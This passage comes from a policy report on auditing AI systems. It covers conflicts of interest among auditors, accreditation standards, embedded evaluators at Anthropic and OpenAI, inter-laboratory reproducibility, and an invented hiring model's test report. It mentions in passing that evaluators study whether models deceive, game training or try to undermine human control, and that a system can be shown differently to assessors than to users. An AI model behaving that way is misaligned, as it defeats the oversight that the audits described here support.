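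*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes real companies that have done similar things. Pymetrics, which sold hiring software, helped frame the questions its auditors would ask. HireVue controlled the scope of its audit and made people sign a confidentiality agreement before they could read the results. Clearview AI claimed its facial recognition was "100% accurate across all demographic groups", which did not answer the legal objections to how it had collected the faces. Raji and colleagues conclude that a third-party audit may work no differently from a first-party one if the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards.

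A provider can also hire several auditors and publish only the best report. If a model that should fail has a 20% chance of passing each audit by luck, it has a 49% chance of passing at least one of three independent audits. Readers of a published audit therefore need to know how many others the provider commissioned.

### Remedies in financial audit and product testing

| | Financial audit of US public companies | Product testing |
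|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays | The company | Usually the manufacturer |
| Other services | The law bars auditors from selling many of them to audit clients | Accreditation standards restrict consulting |
| Rotation | The lead partner must change periodically | Rarely required |
| Liability | Regulators can fine auditors or bar them from the industry | The manufacturer remains responsible for an unsafe product |
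| Checks on assessors | A public oversight board inspects audits | Accreditation bodies assess laboratories, and regulators spot-check products |

Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit schemes. In all six that used private third-party auditors, the audited company chose and paid the auditor, and the auditor needed accreditation. Only two of the 13 required auditors to be rotated.

There is fairly strong evidence that who pays assessors affects how accurately they report. In a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a central pool paid them than when the audited firm did. The trial also assigned auditors at random and rechecked some of their readings, so payment may not explain the whole improvement. Studies of vehicle inspection support the same conclusion. Car owners who can choose an inspector prefer lenient ones, and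 they tend not to return to emissions stations that fail their cars.

Selling other services to the same client is also risky. Before its collapse, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that emissions-testing stations with more to sell were more likely to pass cars that should have failed, and that financial auditors who hoped to sell a client other services did worse audits. One study found no such effect on expert reports about takeovers. A firm that helped a provider design its bias tests should still not audit them, since it would be judging its own work.

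The evidence on rotating auditors is mixed. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient towards sites they had inspected before. But a study of financial auditors found few benefits from changing the lead partner, although companies corrected more of their past accounts in the two years after the change. A new auditor also has to learn the client's systems. With so few people qualified to audit AI, changing the person in charge is probably more practical than changing the firm.

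The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the work of financial auditors. Auditors it could inspect did better audits than auditors it could not. The second group mostly audited foreign companies, so other differences between countries could explain part of the gap. The board's inspectors have also repeatedly found auditors completing checklists mechanically, in ways that could miss serious problems.

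Liability gives auditors a reason to be careful, but *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a small AI auditor might refuse to examine the riskiest systems because it could face claims far larger than its fees. The paper proposes legal protection for auditors who follow best practice, which seems reasonable as long as careless auditors remain liable.

All this evidence comes from outside AI, and exhaust emissions are easier to measure than fairness. But the incentives are similar enough that anyone who wants to let AI providers choose and pay their auditors should have to explain why the result would be different in AI.

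### How accreditation works

In the EU, accreditation has five steps:

1. Each member state appoints one national accreditation body, which must be non-profit.
2. Accreditation bodies from other countries review its work.
3. It examines a laboratory or certification body against an international standard, watches its staff at work, and lists the activities that the accreditation covers.
4. The laboratory or certification body assesses the provider's product or organisation.
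5. The accreditation body returns periodically, and can suspend or withdraw the accreditation.

Laboratories pay the bodies that accredit them, so the payment problem also affects accreditation. But a European laboratory generally has to use its own country's accreditation body, so it cannot easily shop around for a lenient one. The United States has several competing accreditation bodies.

Which standard applies depends on what the assessor does.

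| Standard | Who must meet it | Main requirements | What the assessor's report or certificate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes or services | No consulting on what they certify, and someone outside the evaluation makes the final decision | Whether a product meets stated requirements |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Competent staff, valid methods and attention to measurement uncertainty | Results for the items tested |
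| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | Auditors who understand AI, and enough time for each audit | How an organisation manages AI |

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems.

ISO/IEC 17025 is the most useful of the three for measuring fairness, privacy and robustness. If a laboratory declares that a result meets a limit, it must document the rule it used, including how the rule accounts for the risk of a wrong verdict. The invented model's impact ratio of 0.88 had an interval of 0.77 to 1.01, so a laboratory could not report a pass against the 0.8 limit without explaining how it treated the uncertainty.

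Accreditation does not guarantee that a competent laboratory will test the right thing. Raji and colleagues point out that NIST's face recognition tests did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019. NIST then found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Similarly, if nobody had specified a strong privacy attack, a laboratory could run a weak one flawlessly.

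Lam and colleagues distinguish auditors who run the tests themselves from auditors who check the client's tests. They prefer the second approach, partly because auditors may not be able to judge their own testing impartially, but they concede that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping. ISO/IEC 17065 offers a compromise by allowing the same body to test a product and decide on its certificate, as long as the person who makes the decision took no part in the testing.

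### What a management certificate leaves out

A company can hold an accredited certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, even if no outsider has tested its models. The certification body interviews staff and reviews a sample of policies and records to check that the company manages AI as the standard requires.

Suppose two providers both have a written procedure for bias testing. The first sets a minimum impact ratio of 0.8, and its model scores 0.88. The second sets a minimum of 0.6 and records its reasons, and its model scores 0.65. Both follow their procedures, so both could be certified, although the second model treats the groups much less equally. The same could happen with limits on privacy leaks or lost accuracy.

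Management certificates normally last three years, with a check each year, but a provider might retrain its model every month. A buyer should read the certificate's scope, because it may cover only part of the company, and ask separately for test results on the version for sale.

### Bodies designated under the EU AI Act

In the EU, a national authority must designate a body as a notified body before it can carry out conformity assessments under the AI Act, even if it is accredited. Bodies usually show their competence with an accreditation certificate, but those without one can submit other documents. A notified body must be independent of the provider it assesses and the provider's competitors, and it may not offer consulting that would compromise its judgement.

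The Commission lists designated bodies in its public NANDO database, and the number changes as member states add or remove them. The number is a poor guide to readiness, because a body may be designated for only some kinds of system and the technical standards it would apply are still missing. A biometrics provider should therefore ask a body what it is designated to assess and when it could start.

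Verma and colleagues describe notified bodies as responsible for evaluating high-risk AI in fields such as employment and education, but most providers in those fields are allowed to assess their own systems. Having more notified bodies would therefore not give the invented hiring model an outside assessor.

### A proposal for auditing frontier companies

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four levels of assurance for audits of companies that build the most capable models. The levels describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. They do not rate safety, so an auditor could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

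| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, and some internal information | Most of what the company states | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Some model internals, safety documents and staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not deceiving anyone | $1 million or more |
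| 3. High | Years | All models, and any system or decision | That the monitoring works | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Very little | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal recommends the first level for all frontier developers and, soon, the second level for the leading ones. It described the top two levels as infeasible at the time and its own cost estimates as highly uncertain.

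It would also create a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This body would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work (perhaps by having a second auditor repeat it) and withdraw credentials or impose fines. Governments would approve its standards, and its board would include many people from outside both the AI and auditing industries. That would reduce the risk of capture, although the body would still need people who understand frontier models, and most of them work in the AI industry.

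The proposal discusses funding audits through insurers, regulators, business customers or an industry levy, but recommends none of these because there is little evidence about which would work. From the third level up, however, the money must come from someone other than the audited company. The proposal's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations already evaluate AI companies and could gain from greater demand for audits, but their staff also know the practical problems better than most.

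The proposed audits cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. Robustness comes under misuse and unintended behaviour, and leaks of users' data come under information security. Fairness between groups is not a category of its own, so even a very high level of assurance could leave a buyer with no information about how a model treats different job applicants.

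### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. Сизов's Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), quotes the terms in detail. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four assessors a month later. Two of them, Transluce and Apollo Research, described their pilots in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

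| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Assessors | Six people from METR | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have | A secure on-site environment, within an agreed scope |
| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
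| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Comment on the limits | METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified | Apollo Research can explain the conditions and limitations of its work |

Anthropic's terms for METR are broader, particularly on access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI did it voluntarily. The right to discuss redactions and limits is valuable in both arrangements because it lets readers tell whether an assessor found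 nothing or was unable to look.

Independence is harder to secure. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Accenture is too large to depend on one client's fees, but it earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it may have other reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

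METR took no payment for its review of Claude Opus 5.5, but it may have other conflicts of interest. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at will. Anthropic's power to revoke that authority is the more serious objection. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

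Access also does not guarantee that a test is sound. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science and evaluators' independence. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

The announced work barely covers fairness or privacy. Transluce is reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to game the training process. Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to undermine human control over them. Accenture's work includes testing safeguards, which is relevant to robustness to misuse. OpenAI's list of earlier outside tests of GPT-5 had a similar focus, covering autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. Evaluators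 with employee-like access could examine what personal data a model has memorised, but only if their scope included it.

These arrangements are voluntary. Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A legal duty makes it harder for a company to stop the audits after a bad report, but this one covers only large frontier developers, so it would not apply to a small provider like the one in the invented example.

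### Checking that users get the system the assessor saw

A system can be presented differently to an assessor than to its users, by accident or on purpose. Other kinds of inspection have the same problem. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients found the wards cleaner during inspection periods. In nursing homes, unannounced inspections gave better information about the quality of care, although announced ones could be better for finding organisational problems.

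When an AI system's behaviour changes, the reason is often innocent. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that companies have updated models partway through an evaluation, or switched to weaker versions when their computers were overloaded. Changing the product's instructions, filters or data sources can also alter its behaviour, even if the model stays the same.

Version control means keeping a dated record of every version of the model and its settings. If the audit report identifies the version tested, the auditor can compare that version with the one in use. But the provider keeps these records, so the auditor also needs to check the live product, preferably without notice and with an ordinary customer's access.

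If the hypothetical hiring model always gives the same answer to the same CV, the auditor can resubmit a sample of CVs after release, and any changed decision would show that the system has changed. A language model's answers to the same input vary, so the auditor would have to compare many answers statistically. Matching results are reassuring, but the system could still differ in ways the sample did not reveal.

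*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that an audit's conclusions should lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. It suggests reviewing a company's governance once or twice a year, major releases and incidents as they happen, and the behaviour of live systems continuously. There is no consensus on which changes are large enough to require a new audit. Retraining a hiring tool, changing its selection threshold or switching to another supplier's model should always require one. The provider could make smaller changes without a new audit if the auditor's sample still gave the same results.

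## What a standard assessment regime would need

Under a working regime, two laboratories that test the same AI system would get roughly the same result, and a buyer in another country could rely on it. Such a regime needs eight parts, most of which depend on those before them. For example, nobody can sensibly recognise a foreign laboratory's results without knowing how much results vary between laboratories.

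| Part | What exists | What is missing | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | International vocabularies and technical reports | One testable meaning for each property, free to read | Standards bodies |
| Rule for choosing measures | Lists of measures, and checklists | A rule that leads two assessors to the same measure | Standards bodies and regulators |
| Test methods for each sector | General methods, and a few sector tests | Named tests and limits for uses such as hiring | Sector regulators and professional bodies |
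| Secret, renewed reference data | Photographs for testing face recognition | Similar collections for hiring, lending and other uses | National measurement institutes |
| Common report format | System cards, AI Verify reports and an Indian template | Fixed fields for counts, uncertainty and who set the limits | Standards bodies |
| Public register | Results scattered across company websites | Current and past reports in one place | Regulators |
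| Triggers for reassessment | General duties to monitor systems | Agreed changes that make a result lapse | Standards bodies |
| Recognition across borders | Accreditation bodies that review one another | Evidence that laboratories' results agree | Accreditation bodies and measurement institutes |

A regulator could start on the report format and the register before the first four parts are in place. Both would be useful even while providers still choose their own measures, because readers could at least see which measures each provider used.

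### Definitions, measures and methods

A standard assessment regime would need a better definition of robustness. According to *Lost in Vagueness*, the technical report on neural networks that Europe has adopted describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no system can do. Researchers often use other definitions, partly because copyright restricts access to the standards. A usable definition would require the assessor to specify what must stay stable, under which changes, and within what limit.

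Assessors have many measures of fairness but no rule for choosing between them. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports that IEEE, an engineering association, has been developing a standard that matches definitions of fairness to measures and test cases. That would help, but two assessors could still pick different measures from it. A rule for AI systems used in hiring could name the main measure and require providers to give written reasons for using a different one.

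Sector methods could build on general ones. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) proposes that general standards define families of tests without setting limits, and that a "profile" for each sector add the limits. For software that helps prioritise patients, the profile could take the general robustness tests and set the minimum share of sick patients the software must detect. A profile for rail transport could use the same tests with different limits.

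*Lost in Vagueness* adds that each sector needs its own list of perturbations, with their causes and possible remedies. A list for hiring might include scanning errors, unusual layouts and misspellings. Medical regulators are used to judging products, but hiring has no close equivalent. Assessing hiring systems would probably fall to equality bodies and labour inspectorates, which would need technical help.

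### India's fairness standard

India has come closest to putting several of these parts in one document. In 2023 the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government body, published a standard for assessing and rating fairness. The developer answers a questionnaire about the risk of bias, selects measures and thresholds, and then tests the system. The standard includes a template for reporting the results.

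The test produces a Bias Index for each protected characteristic, such as sex, and a single Fairness Score for the whole system. Both come from earlier research. *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* (2022) proposed the score and a certificate that third-party auditors would issue. India's electronics ministry is funding a tool called Nishpaksh to carry out the assessments. Some proposals would have universities act as auditors, on the grounds that they are less likely to have corporate conflicts of interest.

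The standard covers only tabular data and supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It therefore would not cover a hiring model that takes free-text CVs as input. *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (2025) proposes extending the standard to images, text and generative AI.

The Fairness Score can also mislead. Agarwal and Agarwal describe a model that predicts whether people will repay loans, trained on old German data but intended for an Asian country. Its impact ratio by sex was 0.88, the same as the invented hiring model's. Its Fairness Score was 0.90 out of 1, and rose to 0.91 after an adjustment to reduce bias by sex. Yet their checklists showed that the data was out of date, came from a very different society, and lacked some characteristics that would matter to the intended users. They concluded that the score gave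 a misleading impression of fairness and that checklists should be used as well. The example is also a good reason not to publish the score on its own.

The score may still spread. Agarwal and Nene report that a study group at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has listed it in a draft on the quality of conversational AI, including voice chatbots. This would extend the score well beyond the tabular models that the Indian standard covers. The ITU has also adopted a separate recommendation, F.748.77, on assessing foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many products. It describes an overall workflow and the dimensions to assess in specific domains (ITU, 2025). According to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*, these dimensions include performance, reliability and security, so the recommendation is not a fairness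 standard.

### Where the published designs conflict

| Design | How it divides the work | Who sets the limits | How it keeps up with change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lost in Vagueness* | General standards, then standards for each domain | Providers, with guidance for their domain | A living repository of good practice |
| Bisconti and Galisai | General standards, then sector profiles | The sector profile | Regularly updated stress tests |
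| Agarwal and Agarwal | Seven stages in a system's life, from purpose to use | The developer, at the first stage | Monitoring and retraining after release |
| Agarwal and Nene | Five layers, from law to certification, each with an owner | Left mostly to standards such as India's | Changes to one layer at a time |

All four designs combine general elements with elements specific to the system's use, and all include assessment after release. Avinash Agarwal, an official in India's telecoms ministry, co-wrote both Indian designs, so the consensus is slightly weaker than it seems.

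The designs also conflict, most seriously over how to keep tests current. *Lost in Vagueness* proposes a repository, maintained by the European standards bodies, to which providers could add new methods and experiences, though these would be only informative until the standards bodies made an official update. Bisconti and Galisai stress that standards must match the law precisely, clause by clause, because a vague match weakens the presumption of conformity and invites litigation. If both proposals were adopted, a provider would still be legally protected if it used an outdated official test, but would gain no protection from using a better attack from the repository.

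As a compromise, the official standard could require the strongest suitable tests on a dated list, which an expert committee would update every six months. The European Commission might refuse to endorse a standard whose content could change after its review, so it would probably have to approve each new list.

The designs also differ in how they score systems. Agarwal and Agarwal want one universal rating so that buyers can compare any two models. The two European papers propose measures that depend on the use, so scores can't be compared across sectors. This seems a small loss, since hardly anyone has to choose between systems with different uses, such as a hiring tool and a tumour detector.

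The sector profile is the best option in the table for setting limits, because it leaves the choice to neither providers nor the writers of a general standard.

### What measurement science adds

Before engineers set a tolerance for a product test, they often have several laboratories test the same item. BSI's *Guidance on how to conduct round robin tests* distinguishes repeatability (how much results vary within one laboratory) from reproducibility (how much they vary between laboratories). Both matter for setting uncertainty margins and tolerances. Guthrie (2007) lists what the organisers must decide, including which laboratories take part, how many items they test, how stable the items are, and how many times each laboratory repeats the measurement. For AI, keeping the item stable means giving every laboratory the same frozen copy of the model.

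*Metric Hub* (2026), a library of measures for medical AI, gives a formula based on the international standard ISO 5725:

S_R² = [1/(p − 1)] × Σ(ȳᵢ − ȳ)² + (1 − 1/n) × S_r²

S_R is the standard deviation of results from different laboratories, and S_r is the standard deviation within one laboratory. Each of the p laboratories makes n measurements. The average for laboratory i is ȳᵢ, and the average across laboratories is ȳ.

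Suppose three laboratories test how far reformatting CVs lowers the invented hiring model's accuracy. Each designs its own layouts and runs the test four times. Accuracy falls by an average of 4, 6 and 8 points at the three laboratories, and S_r is 1 point. S_R² is then 4 + 0.75 × 1 = 4.75, so S_R is about 2.2 points.

The agreed limit is a fall of 8 points. At the conventional 5% significance level, a single laboratory would have to measure a fall of about 4.4 points or less to show that the average across laboratories was within the limit. The model's 6-point fall would not be enough, although it passed when the only uncertainty considered was the number of applicants. (Three laboratories give only a rough estimate of the spread, so a real exercise should include more.)

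A committee with these figures could specify the layouts more tightly to reduce the spread, or allow for the spread when setting the limit. If it set the limit without the figures, a provider could look for the laboratory that tended to measure 4 points.

### Comparisons between AI laboratories

Government institutes have begun to make such comparisons for AI, though not yet in the form a limit would require. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B.

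| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems, % correct | 96.2 (89.9 at first) | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| Reading comprehension, F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

Although the institutes had agreed to use the same benchmark, their results on the maths problems initially differed by more than 5 points. They compared code and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answer from the text in different ways.

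On the reading test, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The US team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions. The standard deviation of the three results is 4.7 points, more than ten times the margins the UK and US teams stated for their own scores. Those margins therefore reflected very little of the uncertainty a buyer would face when comparing results from different institutes.

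Neither test measured fairness, privacy or robustness. The closest comparison for privacy is *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), in which the Korean and Singaporean institutes tested whether AI agents leak sensitive information during ordinary office work. In one scenario, an agent must send a meeting summary to a partner company without revealing that its own side is considering suing that company.

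The two institutes each designed six scenarios, and each ran all 12 on software it had built separately. They tested three models, running each scenario ten times per model. A run counted as safe if the agent met every criterion for handling data, and as fully successful if it also did the task correctly.

| Scenarios | Model | Fully successful, Singapore | Fully successful, Korea | Safe, Singapore | Safe, Korea |
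|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's | A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 51.7% | 56.7% |
| Singapore's | B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Singapore's | C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 55.0% | 47.5% |
| Korea's | A | 21.4% | 20.0% | 46.4% | 40.0% |
| Korea's | B | 36.4% | 31.7% | 60.0% | 52.9% |
| Korea's | C | 19.2% | 18.3% | 36.5% | 38.0% |

Five of the six pairs of success rates differ by at most 5 points, but the pair for model B on Singapore's scenarios differs by 23. In a single comparison, chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. Chance is a more plausible explanation than that figure suggests, because there were six comparisons and the same few scenarios were run repeatedly. The safety results differ by at most 8 points throughout, so the 23-point gap comes almost entirely from whether the agent completed the task correctly.

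This is encouraging for privacy testing, but two laboratories are too few to give a good estimate of how much results vary. They also shared their scoring criteria and used the same AI model as judge, which probably made their results more alike. They treated incomplete runs differently. Singapore's figures exclude 17 runs that reached its step limit, while no Korean run reached its limit.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger exercise involving more countries. However, Singapore ran the main tests on data leaks and fraud, and other participants mostly checked the results in their own languages. The exercise therefore gives little information about how much independent laboratories' results would differ.

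Apparently no one has published a comparison of different laboratories' results on the same fairness or robustness test. Even within one laboratory, results can be unstable. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports that an automated judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of items when asked again, at the setting meant to minimise randomness. In a related benchmark, researchers measured the difference between two experimental set-ups several times under identical conditions, and the results had a median spread of 14.4 points and a maximum of 32.7. They do not report improvements smaller than the spread between repeats, a rule any standard could adopt.

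National measurement institutes are the obvious organisers of such comparisons. In *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024), Britain's National Physical Laboratory describes measurement as the area of trustworthy AI where it has most to offer. Providers would also benefit. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that better measurement reduces the need for large safety margins.

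### Secret data, retesting and recognition

Keeping test data secret stops providers from training on the answers, but they can still learn from repeated scores. Suppose a provider submits 20 versions of a hiring model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, to a secret test of 1,000 CVs. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the highest of the 20 scores will average about 82.4% by luck alone. The test's owner should therefore limit the number of attempts, publish how many each provider made, and replace the data regularly.

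Keeping the test set secret makes it harder for outsiders to check the test. Bisconti and Galisai want providers to supply a ready-made software environment in which third parties can rerun the tests. A measurement institute could publish the method and a practice set, keep the current test set secret, and release each test set after retiring it so that outsiders can check past results. For hiring, the institute would also need applicants' consent or another legal basis for holding their CVs, and money to pay experts to judge the CVs.

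Results also need an expiry rule. Bisconti and Galisai suggest separating what a provider can monitor continuously, what needs periodic testing, and which changes require a formal reassessment. The provider would write down the rule for reassessment in advance. The ITU has a monitoring standard for one sector, which CADE's *ITU adopts standard for monitoring AI systems in telecom networks* summarises. A hiring profile could require a new fairness test if any group's selection rate moved more than 5 points from the reported figure. (The 5 points are for illustration.)

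Countries could recognise one another's measurements and still judge the results by their own rules. An accredited laboratory in Seoul can calculate an impact ratio for a buyer in Paris, but French and EU law determine whether that ratio is acceptable. If comparisons had shown that the two countries' laboratories usually agree, recognising measurements would spare the provider most of the cost of a second test.

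### A one-page report for the invented model

The report below brings together results for the invented hiring model. All the details are invented, and the intervals cover sampling error only.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version 1, at the employer's settings |
| Use | Selecting job applicants for the next stage |
| Assessor | The provider's own test team, with no outside check |
| Access | Queries, training records and the employer's decisions |
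| People | 1,000 applicants in groups A and B, plus 100 who did not state their group |
| Who judged applicants qualified | The employer's recruiters, with no independent review |
| Source of the limits | The US four-fifths rule for the impact ratio, the provider for both 2% limits, and the provider and employer together for the 8 points |
| Not tested | Age, disability, other languages and other employers |
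| Other assessments of this version | None |
| Expires | After retraining or any change to the selection threshold |

| Measure | Limit | Result | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio, B to A | At least 0.8 | 0.88 (176 of 400 against 300 of 600) | 0.77 to 1.01 | Inconclusive |
| Impact ratio, men in B to men in A | None set | 0.53 (64 of 200 against 180 of 300) | 0.43 to 0.67 | Below 0.8 |
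| Gap in true positive rate | None set | 0 points (240 of 300 and 128 of 160) | −8 to 8 points | No limit to judge by |
| Training records identified, with 1% of others wrongly flagged | At most 2% | 1.4% (14 of 1,000) | 0.8% to 2.3% | Inconclusive |
| Decisions changed by a misspelling | At most 2% | 1.5% (15 of 1,000) | 0.8% to 2.5% | Inconclusive |
| Fall in accuracy after reformatting, everyone | At most 8 points | 6 points (800 right, then 740) | 4.6 to 7.7 points | Within the limit |
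| Fall in accuracy after reformatting, group B | At most 8 points | 9 points (320 right, then 284) | 6.4 to 12.2 points | Inconclusive |

The line on men in group B is the most important on the page, but the provider could have left it out and still made its fairness claim. A standard format should therefore require the lowest result among all combined groups that are large enough to measure.

Few providers would volunteer a page like this, since it supports only one of their limits and a competitor could still advertise an "unbiased" tool. The format would have to be compulsory for every provider. Bisconti and Galisai's design would back the page with a longer file that links each claim to its test report and lists later changes to the system. Auditors and authorities could inspect the file without the provider having to publish trade secrets.

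### Objections

Some researchers worry that standards will lock in immature methods. Bisconti and Galisai accept that evaluation practices are immature, and *Lost in Vagueness* notes that benchmarks can become obsolete within months. This concern is a strong argument against writing particular attacks or question sets into a standard that takes years to revise. The case against standardising the report is much weaker, because a requirement to publish counts and intervals will not go out of date when someone invents a better attack.

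Checklists can also encourage box-ticking. Agarwal and Agarwal's questions include whether the data covers all sections of society, and a careless developer could just answer yes. But in their loan example, the checklists revealed the problem that the score did not show. Questions like these work better when they require a number or a document as the answer and an assessor checks a random sample of the answers.

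Cost is a more serious problem for small firms, partly because much of the work is the same whether a provider has five customers or 500. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together, that is 5% to 9% of the system's value. The estimate predates the final Act and its standards, so actual costs may be quite different.

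Shared standards can reduce some of these costs, because without them each provider has to design its own tests and persuade each customer that the tests are adequate. Free tools and public reference data would also help. A small provider may still struggle to find the roughly 2,050 applicants needed to support the hypothetical fairness claim, but it could pool data from several employers or make a narrower claim. Exempting small firms altogether would be a mistake, because an applicant who is unfairly rejected loses the job whatever the size of the company that made the software.

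Providers will tune their products to any fixed test. Keeping the test data secret reduces this for a known task, but a provider can still train its model to handle every perturbation on a published list and neglect others. Assessors should therefore reserve part of each test for unlisted perturbations and report those results separately. Some tuning is harmless, or even the purpose of the test. If a provider trains its model on badly scanned CVs to pass, applicants with badly scanned CVs will benefit.

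General-purpose models are the hardest case, because nobody can list all their uses. The model's developer could test properties that carry over to many products, such as how much personal data the model has memorised, while a company that builds a hiring tool on it could test selection rates. Bisconti and Galisai's proposed statement of scope would list the functions the developer has tested and those it has not, so the company would know where to start. This division fails when a manager pastes CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks for a shortlist, because nobody has built or tested a hiring tool. Employers could be required to test that use or forbid it, but the rule would be very hard to enforce.
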